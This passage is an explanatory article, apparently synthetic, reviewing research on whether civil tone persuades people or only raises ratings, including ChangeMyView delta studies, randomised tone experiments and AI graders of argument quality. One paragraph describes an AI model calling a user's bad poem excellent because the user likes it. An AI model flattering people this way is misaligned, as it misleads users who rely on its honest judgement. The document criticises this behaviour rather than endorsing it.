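# Does civility make arguments more persuasive, or only look better to AI graders?

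## What is meant by civility, persuasion and a persuasiveness score

Civility means arguing in a way that shows respect for the other person and their view, whatever position someone is defending. Persuasion is a change that an argument causes in what people believe or do. Advice on how to argue often recommends civility as a way to persuade, on the grounds that people listen to those who respect them. Psychologists and political scientists test that advice in experiments, and computer scientists look for evidence of it in records of online debate. Researchers have also begun to measure persuasiveness partly with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can judge which of two arguments is more persuasive.

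Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars, and a resident objects that the shops will lose customers. A neighbour could reply in either of these ways:

> I can see why you worry about the shops. I still think the street should close. Most of their customers already come on foot or by bus, and deliveries could arrive before ten in the morning.

> What a moronic thing to worry about. Of course the street should close. Most of their customers already come on foot or by bus, genius, and deliveries could arrive before ten in the morning.

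Both replies give the same two reasons for the same conclusion, but one might shift the resident's opinion of the closure more than the other. Onlookers might rate one as more convincing, and a language model might give it a higher score. Each of these differences is a tone effect, which is the change in an outcome when an argument's manner varies but its content stays the same. Tone can affect one outcome without affecting the others. The resident could resent the rude reply and call it a terrible argument, but still think about what it said about the buses.

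### Civility, incivility and receptiveness

Incivility is a disrespectful manner toward a person or a view, such as insults, mockery, sarcasm or vulgarity. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia count conduct as uncivil only if it breaks a norm of politeness and people judge it socially inappropriate. Friends who trade insults over a card game break a politeness norm, but people usually don't judge their behavior inappropriate.

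Political theorists often use "civility" to mean more than politeness. John Rawls's "duty of civility", for instance, is a duty to justify political rules by reasons that every citizen could accept, which someone with impeccable manners can fail to do. Muddiman noted in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility* (2017) that research on incivility tends to start from theories of either politeness or deliberation, and rarely from both. She treats impoliteness as incivility at the personal level and distinguishes it from incivility at the public level. Here civility means only politeness. Giving reasons, listening and being ready to compromise are deliberative norms, which a person can follow while being rude. The neighbour's two replies, for example, give the same number of reasons.

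Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked over 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to type out a political position that mattered to them and their reasons for it. A language model then wrote a new counterargument for each participant. The researchers independently randomised whether it used evidence or emotion, whether its tone was respectful or disrespectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and which party, if any, its author seemed to support. They could therefore estimate the effect of tone separately from the effect of evidence. This control is statistical, because no two participants read the same reasons in different tones, as they would in the high-street example.

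Receptiveness is closely related to civility but easier to teach. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, defined it as using language to communicate a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Typical markers are acknowledging the other side's point, hedging one's own claims, stressing areas of agreement and putting things in positive terms. None of these requires changing one's position. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who likes a poem that an AI model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can be both receptive and independent by saying that it sees why the user likes the poem but finds important flaws in it. If it calls the poem excellent because the user does, it is being deferential, whether its wording is warm or curt.

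Receptiveness also differs from good manners. Northwestern University's *Conversational Receptiveness* describes the aim as making the other person feel heard, which politeness alone may not do. It also suggests using less negation and fewer explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". This is a small problem for anyone who wants to vary manner alone, because removing every "therefore" may leave the reasons in place but takes out some of the words that show how they connect.

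Researchers who rewrite an argument in a new tone therefore need to check whether its content has changed. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite human comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The rewrites were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive on average, and 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. This is good evidence that the rewrites preserved the conclusions, but weaker evidence that they preserved the supporting reasons, which a rewrite can sharpen or drop without changing the verdict.

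People also disagree about what is uncivil. Vargiu and colleagues showed 1,884 Americans tweets in which invented candidates attacked their opponents with insults ("Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons") or ridicule. Participants rated how impolite and inappropriate each attack was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Participants rated attacks from their own party 2.7 points less uncivil, and attacks from the other party 3.9 points more uncivil, than the same kind of attack by a candidate of unknown party. Participants with authoritarian or populist leanings tended to see less incivility, as did those who felt socially marginalised.

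These shifts are modest, and the study's title overstates them. The data supported none of the preregistered predictions. The candidate's gender, outsider status, retaliation and the moral weight of the issue made no difference. Attacks from candidates who presented themselves as tough seemed more uncivil, the opposite of what was predicted. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, so an experimenter who labels a message "uncivil" is averaging over some readers who feel insulted and others who barely notice.

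### What counts as having persuaded someone

At least six different measurements go by the name of persuasiveness.

Attitude change is the difference between what a person believes before and after an argument. Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement on a numerical scale, show them the argument, and ask again. They then subtract the change in a control group that read nothing relevant. If opposition to closing the street falls from 70 to 62 among readers of the civil version and from 70 to 69 in the control group, the argument accounts for 7 points. Researchers can then measure the effect of tone on attitude by repeating the test with the rude version and comparing the two results.

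Behaviour is what people go on to do, and researchers measure it by giving them a chance to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which people talked with an AI system and could then sign a real petition or, as a further outcome, click a screen up to 100 times to raise a donation. The conversations raised petition signing by over 10 percentage points. Their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so neither outcome can be used to measure the other, even though these are the two that look most like real persuasion.

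A delta is a mark given on ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit. A user posts an opinion, explains the reasoning in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter Δ and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015. The discussions are useful for research because many people try to change the same person's mind about the same thing, and that person identifies the reply that worked.

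A delta is still a coarse signal. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modifications of a view and from concessions, where the poster grants a good point without fully changing their mind. A delta is a yes-or-no mark awarded by one person, and it probably misses smaller shifts. It also depends on things outside the text. Tan and colleagues found that when at least ten people had challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The forum describes itself as dedicated to civil discourse, has moderators, and attracts people who have agreed in advance that they may be wrong. Open abuse is likely to be rarer there than on the internet at large, which narrows the range of tones available to compare.

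Perceived persuasiveness is readers' rating of how convincing an argument seems. The readers may be the people the argument addresses or onlookers. Their rating need not match the attitude change that the argument causes, but researchers can easily confuse the two in print. Yeomans and colleagues reported that readers rated messages as more persuasive when the writers had followed a recipe for receptiveness. Isley and colleagues, citing that paper, list "greater persuasiveness" among the benefits of receptiveness, which presents the rating as an effect.

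An AI grader is a language model, or a model trained on human ratings, that scores or compares arguments in place of people. To get a score, researchers give it the text and a description of the quality they want judged.

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person being persuaded and reports whether its view has changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' verdicts with those of people who had publicly said whether a reply changed their view. Every model was harder to persuade when it judged as an outside observer rather than speaking as the poster. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a system that records a target's belief repeatedly during a conversation and compares simulated targets with real ones. Ordinary language models told to play the target scored 64 for likeness to humans,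 and a simulator that kept an explicit running estimate of its belief scored 81, compared with 80 for a human reference.

Any measurement based on people's impressions is open to a halo effect, in which their judgement of one quality affects their rating of another. In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, a disrespectful tone made participants think less of the other person's arguments and consider that person less well informed, whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion. This may partly be a sensible guess, since people who jeer may know less on average. But it is a mistake to judge the argument itself by its tone, because adding "genius" to the neighbour's claim about bus passengers doesn't make the claim weaker.

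### Where tone sits in argument quality

Argument quality is how good an argument is by stated standards. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined such standards from theories of logic, rhetoric and debate into a taxonomy with three main aspects. Researchers now adopt this taxonomy more often than any other, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of the field.

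| Aspect | What an argument must do | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | Rest on acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Persuade the target audience, or strengthen its agreement | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Help to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

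Tone counts mainly toward appropriateness. Wachsmuth and colleagues call a style appropriate if the language supports the author's credibility and the emotions the argument appeals to, and if it is proportional to the issue. By this definition, anger about an atrocity can be appropriate, but calling someone moronic over a parking scheme rarely is. Tone also counts toward global acceptability, a dialectical criterion that covers the way the arguments are stated as well as the arguments themselves. Only the logical aspect excludes tone. The two high-street replies have the same premises and conclusion, so they are equally cogent.

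Appropriateness is broader than civility. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, 2023) divides inappropriateness into 14 kinds of flaw, which annotators labelled in 2,191 arguments. Some of the flaws concern respect, such as "missing openness", where the writer rejects opposing arguments without considering them. Others concern vagueness, going off topic or bad spelling. The annotators marked more arguments as hard to understand (774) than as having toxic emotions (594). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.45 for inappropriateness overall and only 0.11 for missing openness. A model trained on labels like these learns to detect unclear writing as well as rudeness.

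Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 arguments on every component. Appropriateness correlated at 0.59 with global acceptability, at 0.34 with effectiveness and at 0.23 with local sufficiency, which is whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. The low correlation with local sufficiency fits the idea that tone and logic are separate. It may be above zero because careful reasoners also tend to write politely, or because the same people scored every component of the same text and their score on one influenced their scores on others. The effectiveness figure calls for caution because it is based on the annotators' judgments of how persuasive each text was, and nobody measured whether the texts persuaded an audience.

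Researchers also use this scheme with AI graders. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models choose the better of two arguments on each of the three aspects. In one version of the instructions for rhetorical quality, the model had to consider which argument's tone and language better suited the topic. A grader that prefers the civil reply under those instructions is following them, but the same preference would be an error when judging logical quality, where the right answer is a tie.

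The other mistake is to read the rhetorical score as a prediction of attitude change. The taxonomy makes this mistake easy because it defines effectiveness as success in persuading the audience and lists appropriateness as a component of effectiveness. Whether an appropriate tone helps to persuade is an empirical question that a rubric can't settle by definition.

Researchers disagree about whether civility makes arguments more persuasive. Some hold that it changes minds because people who feel respected are more willing to listen. Others accept that it improves readers' opinions of an argument and its author, but doubt that it changes their beliefs. Still others think persuasion depends mostly on the information in an argument and little on its manner. Supporters of AI grading argue that models match human judgement closely enough to replace it at scale, while critics suspect that models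 score courtesy as if it were quality. Both groups often treat human ratings as the standard, which assumes that people can tell from reading an argument whether it will change someone's mind.

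## The case that civility changes minds

People who expect civility to persuade usually start from the idea that telling people they are wrong threatens their "face". Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987, uses that term for the self-image that people present in public and want others to respect. If the correction is rude, people lose more face by giving way. If the resident who objected to closing the high street now admits that most shoppers come by bus, they also seem to admit that their worry was moronic, so they may dispute the point about buses to avoid that. "I can see why you worry about the shops" lets them give way without looking stupid.

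Manner may also affect how far the resident trusts the neighbour. A speaker who grants an opponent's point looks fair and objective. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) traces this idea through the philosopher Chaim Perelman to the Roman rhetorician Quintilian. *Change My View?* offers a Bayesian account, in which the effect of new evidence depends on a person's other beliefs, including how reliable they think the source is. Suppose the resident puts the chance that most shoppers come by bus at 30%. If they think the neighbour would make this claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise their estimate to 63%. If the second figure is 70%, their estimate should only reach 33%. So a courteous neighbour who earns more trust can change the resident's belief much more with the same sentence. This matters most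 for claims that are hard to check, so the neighbour's manner should matter less if the council publishes passenger counts.

There are also reasons to expect civility to make arguments less persuasive, so theory alone can't settle the question. *Serving the greater social good for personal gain* (Chiu, Oh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which audiences who saw a debater make a personal attack thought the attacker more competent and forceful than the opponent. Someone who hedges and acknowledges the other side's points may seem unsure, and an opponent may take that as permission to argue more dogmatically.

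### What research on receptiveness has measured

Yeomans and colleagues found a way to measure and teach respectful disagreement. They built an algorithm that scores a text's receptiveness from its words and phrases, based on people's ratings of other texts. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* gives the weights in an updated version. Agreement and acknowledgement, in phrases such as "you are right" and "I understand", have by far the largest weights, at 0.263 and 0.255. Hedges have a weight of 0.037 and negations −0.071. Words that signal reasoning, such as "because", have a weight of only −0.004, so a writer can spell out how reasons connect and still sound receptive.

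According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. An experiment that only adds "please" and "with respect" to an argument may therefore be a poor test of what this research recommends.

The benefits that Yeomans and colleagues found were mostly social. Government executives discussed contentious policies with partners who disagreed with them, and the partners thought the more receptive executives would make better teammates and advisers. The executives' opinions of their own receptiveness did not predict what their partners thought of them. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts at the start of a dispute received fewer personal attacks later. The higher persuasiveness ratings for writers who followed the recipe for receptiveness are the closest evidence of persuasion,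 but they don't show whether any reader changed their position.

The follow-up research, which had 17,184 participants in all, found that opponents did not take advantage of a receptive person. When researchers trained one participant in a political disagreement to be more receptive, the untrained opponent became more receptive too. The opponent didn't always copy the same phrases. For example, one person's hedging could lead the other to express more agreement. The researchers call this indirect accommodation and argue that it takes more engagement with the other person's ideas than mimicry does. This is some support for the claim that respect lowers defences. But the researchers mainly measured the opponents' language and their opinions of each other, and both can improve without anyone changing their mind about the issue.

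In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) report five preregistered experiments on disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines. They trained some vaccine supporters in receptiveness and told others to be as persuasive as possible. Vaccine-hesitant participants then read the supporters' messages or, in one experiment, talked with them live for 15 minutes. The trained supporters were as persuasive as those told to persuade. They also seemed more reasonable and trustworthy than people writing in their natural tone, and the vaccine-hesitant participants were more interested in hearing their views on other topics.

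This is encouraging for believers in civility, because people in the comparison group were trying as hard as they could to persuade and did no better. But it is far from showing that receptiveness persuades more, since a tie would also be expected if manner made no difference. The same research provides a better argument for an indirect effect. Willingness to discuss vaccines rose by 50% when people had learned about receptiveness and knew that their counterpart had too. An argument can't persuade anyone who refuses to have the conversation, so civility could change more minds over time even if it didn't make each argument more persuasive.

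### Which replies win deltas

Deltas on ChangeMyView are a closer measure of a changed mind, because the person who holds the view awards them. To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each challenger who won a delta with one in the same discussion who did not, choosing the person whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary (the number of distinct words in both replies divided by the number in either). Both challengers were therefore addressing the same poster, often with similar claims, which makes differences in style easier to see. The researchers looked for patterns in 3,456 pairs and checked their predictions on 807 later ones.

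Winning replies used calmer words, averaging lower on a scale of emotional intensity where "librarian" is low and "terrorism" is high. This difference remained when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Winners also included more links, and a smaller share of their content words came from the poster's text. The advantage of replying early held even among first-time users of the forum. Exchanging a few messages with the poster was also associated with success, but almost nobody won a delta after five rounds.

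Calm wording is only loosely related to civility. Someone can sneer in very calm words, and a courteous reply about terrorism still has to mention terrorism. The study's other evidence on tone is mixed. Winning replies contained more hedges, but they were also longer, and the difference in the proportion of words that were hedges was not statistically significant. Positive words made up a slightly smaller share of the winners' opening replies. Length alone predicted the winner better than any of these measures. Choosing the longer text picked the winner in 60% of pairs of opening replies and 66% of pairs of whole exchanges, compared with 50% for guessing.

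In *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) used automatic classifiers to label emotions in 11,567 comments from the same collection. Replies that the classifiers associated with disgust, or with guilt and shame, were less likely to win. Going from a 0% to a 100% estimated chance of guilt or shame multiplied the odds of a delta by 0.64, and for disgust the figure was 0.75. The researchers noticed that writers usually aimed these emotions at the topic or at another participant, as in "that thinking is very dumb". Such remarks are the study's closest measure of contempt, and the result is in line with what supporters of civility would predict.

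Anger, however, had no significant relation to deltas. The classifiers found it in 56% of the comments, but the forum bans hostility, so much of it was probably indignation about the subject. Each additional hedge was associated with 3% higher odds of a delta, though longer replies have room for more hedges. Even if these associations are real, they explain little about who won a delta. All the features in the researchers' fullest model together accounted for about 1.4% of the variation, by a rough measure of fit.

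*Change My View?* gives the strongest forum result in favour of civility. Its dataset contains 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from the archive that Tan and colleagues assembled. A language model listed the strategies in replies, and the researchers grouped these into ten categories. The model then marked which categories each reply contained. A positive coefficient in the table means that a strategy was associated with higher odds of a delta, and a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a coefficient that far from zero.

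| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting boundaries and limitations | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing and redefining | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Providing alternative perspectives | −0.14 | 0.157 |
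| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

The coefficient of 0.86 for concession doesn't translate into a single multiplier on the odds of a delta, because each strategy's effect can also vary with a language model's forecast of how the discussion will end. In an ordinary model of this kind, it would mean that concession multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The two most relational strategies still clearly rank highest. The researchers suggest that people need some assurance of the speaker's goodwill, which concession and empathy provide, before they can take in evidence. Attacking someone's reasoning directly may instead bring to mind the background beliefs on which the two sides differ most.

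The table is less clear about incivility. The paper's abstract reports that attacks on credibility reduce the odds of a delta, but none of the ten categories isolates such attacks. "Questioning authority" is grouped under challenging arguments with pointing out flaws, which a critic can do politely. Personal attacks fall under emotional appeals, which had a coefficient of almost exactly zero. But that category was rare and also included emotional language and rhetorical questions, so the result doesn't show that insults are harmless. The case for civility here therefore depends on the benefits of concession and empathy, with little direct evidence about whether rudeness makes arguments less persuasive.

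Concession is also partly about content, because it includes offering a compromise. A neighbour who proposes closing the high street only at weekends is asking the resident to accept less. Since a poster can award a delta for a slight change of view, a more modest proposal should earn one more often, whatever its tone. Concession would then look persuasive even if courteous wording had no effect.

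Musi and colleagues used a narrower definition of concession, and the advantage disappeared. They counted a concession only when a writer accepted a point the other person had made and then made a contrasting claim, as in "I agree with you that quality matters, but...". They examined sentences containing "but", "though", "however" or "while" in paired winning and losing replies, again from the archive of Tan and colleagues. An expert found 99 of these concessions in winning replies and 130 in losing ones. Crowdworkers labelled two samples, finding 78 in winning replies and 101 in losing ones in the first, and 85 and 83 in the second. Only the difference in the first crowdworker sample was statistically significant.

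These are counts of concessions rather than rates per reply, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other only moderately at best, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But the conflict with *Change My View?* is hard to dismiss, because both studies drew on the same archive. The most likely explanation is that one counted phrases like "I agree, but", while the other counted a broader category that includes real compromise and common ground. If so, people may win deltas by giving something up, and the courteous phrase alone may do little.

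Musi and colleagues have another explanation. Everyone on the forum is expected to argue charitably, so readers may treat "I see your point, but" as routine and give the writer no credit for it. The same words could be more persuasive where people usually insult each other. This is plausible, but the researchers would need deltas or a similar measure from a less civil forum to test it.

They also looked at comments on Yahoo News, where annotators had marked whether each comment contained persuasive language or seemed intended to persuade. Among comments containing "but", "though", "however" or "while", a classifier found concessions in 49% of those marked persuasive and 33% of the rest. The classifier was not very accurate, so the figures are rough. Even so, the annotators tended to mark comments with concessions as persuasive more often, while posters on ChangeMyView gave deltas about equally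 often to replies with and without them. One would expect this pattern if concessions mainly make an argument sound persuasive.

### What audiences reward

Chiu and colleagues analysed the 100 political debates with the most votes on Debate.org, a site where two people argue in writing and spectators vote on who won. The debates contained 472,652 words by 200 debaters, and 1,750 people voted. The researchers examined how the person who started each debate expressed disagreement in the first sentence of each message. They classed phrases such as "I do not agree" as polite, a plain "disagree" as blunter, and words like "debunk" as harsh rejection. They controlled for the age, sex, politics and other characteristics of debaters and voters.

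Each voter could give either debater up to seven points, so the margin could range from −7 to 7. Using "not agree" in one more round than average was associated with a margin 0.30 points better, and using harsh rejection in one more round with a margin 0.32 points worse. Each difference is about 2% of the scale. Plain "disagree" made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that "not agree" softens readers' emotional reaction because it takes longer to process than "disagree", but they did not test this.

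The votes rated the debaters' performance, so someone could give a debater seven points without changing their opinion on gay marriage or gun control. Politeness theory is also about the face of the person being addressed, but the votes came from spectators, whose face was never at risk. The study therefore supports the idea that audiences prefer polite debaters, but it doesn't test whether an opponent gives way more easily when treated with respect.

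*Don't Be Rude*, an article from the Texas McCombs business school, describes research by Andrew Whinston and colleagues on more than 400,000 sets of questions and answers from an online information forum. People who asked questions favoured polite answers. This too shows a preference rather than a change of mind, and people who ask for information may have no opposing view to give up.

Isley and colleagues controlled content much more tightly. In a preregistered experiment, they tested their receptive rewrites, which kept the original verdict. Two hundred people each read accounts of five personal conflicts. For each conflict, they saw a reply telling someone that they had behaved badly, next to its rewrite. Reddit users or AI models wrote the original replies. The rewrites hardly changed the average length, adding about six words to the human replies and removing less than one from the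 models' replies.

Readers rated the receptive rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher in quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, a large effect. The gain for the models' replies was only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already much more receptive. Readers also expected the person in the wrong to listen more to the receptive version. On a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite), they averaged 1.00 for human replies and 0.24 for the models' replies. Readers who agreed with the verdict liked the receptive human rewrites slightly more than readers did overall, so sympathy with the person at fault can't explain these preferences.

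This is good evidence that tone, or something that changes along with it, affects how people judge a reply. The rewrites could also have been more fluent, as the researchers acknowledge. But the readers were predicting whether someone else would listen, not receiving a reply about their own conduct. Their predictions may reflect the common advice about civility that the experiment might seem to confirm. Seeing both versions together would also have drawn their attention to tone, the main difference between them. A person who receives only one reply can't make that comparison.

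### Whether the link is causal

Of these studies, only those using ChangeMyView recorded people's own reports of a changed view in ordinary online arguments, and none of them randomly assigned who received a civil reply. Tan and colleagues say they do not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings. Estimating the effect of tone from such data requires working out what would have happened if the same person had made the same argument rudely, and several features of the forum make that difficult.

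One problem is that people who take care over their manners may also take care over their evidence. Imagine 500 civil replies, of which 300 cite a source, and 500 rude ones, of which 100 do. Suppose that replies with a source win a delta 10% of the time and replies without one 4% of the time, whatever their tone. The civil replies will then win 38 deltas and the rude ones 26, or 7.6% against 5.2%. Civility seems to raise the chance of winning by almost half when it does nothing. In general, if evidence helps equally in either tone, the gap that a researcher observes is

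> true effect of tone + (effect of evidence × difference in how often civil and rude replies have it)

which in this example is 0 + (6 points × 0.4), or 2.4 points. Length and effort can inflate the estimate in the same way.

Tan and colleagues reduce this bias by pairing replies with similar vocabulary, and cutting replies to equal length removes the advantage of longer ones. Neither step ensures that the evidence is equally good. *Change My View?* controls for the presence of logic and evidence, but its label may cover a passing mention as well as a strong use, so differences in quality remain. Researchers can also control for too much. If civility works by keeping the poster in the conversation long enough to hear more reasons, holding length constant removes part of its real effect.

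Rudeness can also be a result of failing to persuade. A challenger who has explained something three times to a stubborn poster may lose patience, and the data will then show harsh words and no delta. Comparing two challengers of the same poster helps, since both face the same stubbornness, but the poster may still have dismissed one and welcomed the other. Opening replies are safer evidence because challengers write them before the poster has answered. Tan and colleagues found a much weaker link between calm words and deltas in opening replies than across whole exchanges. Whole exchanges contain more text, which makes any difference easier to detect, but the pattern is also what we would expect if some of the rudeness came after the argument had stalled.

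In the Debate.org study, people who started debates used harsher rejections against women and also lost to women more often. Harsh language statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in losses. It may have put voters off, but Chiu and colleagues also consider that the few women on the site might have been better debaters who provoked their opponents, in which case some of the harshness was a reaction to losing.

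Moderation pushes the estimate the other way. ChangeMyView bans rudeness, hostility, and accusing anyone of being unwilling to change their view. Replies that moderators delete before researchers collect the data are missing from the comparison. If severe abuse persuades much less than mild sarcasm, the data will understate how much civility helps.

The replies that survive moderation may also be unusual. Suppose that 6 in 100 civil replies win a delta, but only 2 in 100 insulting ones do. If moderators delete 60 of the insulting replies but keep the two winners, perhaps because those made good points, then 2 of the remaining 40 win, or 5%, and most of the penalty for insults disappears from the data. Moderators who ignore argument quality will not distort the success rate in this way, but they will still leave fewer and milder cases to study.

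The posters have also volunteered to have their views challenged, though about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers still ended without a delta. Recruiting open-minded people doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between replies on the forum, but it affects whether the result applies elsewhere. If civility works by making people less defensive, its effect could be larger on ordinary opponents, who are more defensive to begin with. But people who choose a forum for civil discussion may also dislike rudeness more than most, which would make the effect larger there than among people who enjoy heated arguments.

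Posters may award deltas partly for manners. A delta publicly credits another user and raises their place on a leaderboard. A poster may give one to a kind challenger for a good point that barely changed their view. They may also not want to reward someone whose insulting reply did change their mind, even if the forum's rules require it. Civil replies would then win more deltas than their effect on belief justified.

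It is hard to tell whether ChangeMyView data overstate or understate the benefit of civility, because nobody knows how large each bias is. The data would exaggerate the benefit if civil writers also bring better evidence, if writers lose their tempers with stubborn posters, or if posters award deltas out of courtesy. Moderation would hide some of the benefit. Assigning tone at random deals with most of these biases, because neither a writer's diligence nor a poster's stubbornness can then determine who gets the rude version. Measuring belief privately before and after the argument would also deal with deltas awarded out of courtesy.

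## The case that civility improves ratings but not persuasion

People who doubt that civility persuades rely mainly on experiments that assign an argument's tone at random. Readers in these experiments usually think better of the civil argument and of the person who made it. But when researchers also ask about the issue, people who read the civil version have rarely changed their views more than people who read the rude one.

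### What a respectful tone changed

In the largest of these experiments, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, argue against people's own political positions. The 3,303 participants supported the main American and British parties, and each counterargument appeared as a reply from another social media user. Each reply had four parts of one or two sentences, and the researchers chose a version of each part at random.

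| Part of the reply | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tone | Respectful disagreement ("with respect"), or sarcasm and ridicule ("Utter nonsense") |
| Party | The participant's own party, the opposing party, or no party |
| Justification | Evidence against the position, or anger, sadness or frustration that anyone holds it |
| Compromise | Openness to further discussion, or a statement that compromise is unlikely |

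This 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 design has 24 possible combinations. GPT-4 wrote each part from a separate prompt, so an instruction to ridicule the participant in one part couldn't affect the evidence it chose for another.

Participants wrote an answer to the reply, and three coders judged it. They counted an answer as high quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either clearly linked the participant's position to a reason or showed willingness to compromise. A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. The researchers estimate that a reply with all three features and no mention of party would get a high-quality answer 47% of the time, and the opposite kind of reply 24% of the time.

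Some of the nine points follow from the definition of high quality, which excludes sarcastic answers. People who receive sarcasm are more likely to return it, so a respectful tone would raise the score even if it improved nobody's reasoning.

The respectful tone also made participants more open to other viewpoints. The study measured this by asking whether there are valid reasons to disagree about the issue, whether people on the other side are less intelligent, and whether they don't know what they are talking about. Someone can give more generous answers to all three questions without being any closer to switching sides. At the end of the survey, participants could click a link for more information about the arguments on their issue. Half of them did, and tone did not significantly affect whether they clicked.

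To measure positions, the researchers had GPT-4 summarise each participant's original view in strong terms, such as "must" or "in all circumstances", so that participants had room to back away from it. Participants then said how far they agreed with the summary and how certain they were. Neither answer differed significantly between people who read a respectful reply and those who read a disrespectful one. Evidence, openness to compromise and party made no significant difference either.

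One of the study's exploratory results may help explain why tone had so little effect on positions. Evidence and openness to compromise improved people's answers by about as much when the reply was disrespectful as when it was respectful. If ridicule made people stop listening, evidence should have helped less after a rude opening. Participants seem to have taken in what a rude person wrote, even while thinking worse of that person.

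### Why readers mark rude arguments down

The replies without evidence show most clearly why disrespect lowered ratings of the other person's arguments. In these replies, the invented user expressed anger or sadness but gave no argument for disagreeing. About half the participants were rating the arguments of someone who had hardly offered any, and disrespect still lowered their ratings. Since there was no reasoning for the tone to weaken, these human readers must have let their low opinion of the person's manner affect how they rated the arguments, which is a halo effect.

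Other parts of the reply had similar side effects. Participants thought people who were open to compromise made better arguments and knew more about politics, although a sentence about being willing to talk is evidence of neither. They also thought people who cited evidence were less disrespectful, although the researchers had assigned tone separately. Participants seem to have formed one general impression of the person and used it to answer every question.

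Readers may also have given low ratings without misjudging the arguments. The researchers combined two questions, one on whether the person's arguments were strong and one on whether they were reasonable, and "reasonable" can describe someone's manners. Some participants may also have used the survey to get back at a person who had just mocked them. In both cases the rating would fall even though the person's reasons stayed the same, so it would be just as poor a measure of argument quality.

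In *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2019) tested the halo effect by inventing political discussions and varying civility and argument strength independently. Incivility made readers see much less rational argument in the discussion, even when the arguments were relatively strong. When the incivility was especially severe, readers also thought the opposing political group as a whole was less rational.

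Dolan (2019), in *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions*, adds that the research involved three experiments with a total of 356 participants, in which liberals judged conservative arguments and conservatives judged liberal ones. With an average of about 119 people each, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. So the effect on ratings is big enough to show up in small samples, although small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

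These experiments measured how rational an argument seemed. A reader can find a rude argument irrational even if a polite version would have been no more likely to persuade them. Popan nevertheless told Dolan that people who want to persuade their opponents should generally avoid belittling them, because mockery makes good points appear less rational. That advice may be right, but it assumes that arguments persuade less when they appear less rational.

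### The same argument after a polite or rude opening

Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, measured changes of opinion while keeping the argument itself the same. Their first study had 1,340 participants in German-speaking Switzerland and went as follows:

1. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 10. The proposal concerned transgender people's pronouns, pornography in sex education, or the burden of proof in cases of sexual crime. Questions on unrelated topics such as the economy helped to hide the purpose of the study.
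2. They read an online discussion between politicians and citizens. At random, it argued for or against their own view, and its arguments opened politely or rudely.
3. They rated how polite the discussion was, and then rated their agreement with the proposal again.
4. The researchers subtracted the first opinion from the second and counted movement toward the message as positive.

Someone who moved from 3 to 5 after reading arguments in favour would score +2, and someone who moved from 3 to 2 would score −1. The polite and rude versions differed only in their two introductory sentences, which included "I understand that people might have different views, but I cannot agree" in the polite versions and "this is insane!!!" and "complete bullshit!!" in the rude ones.

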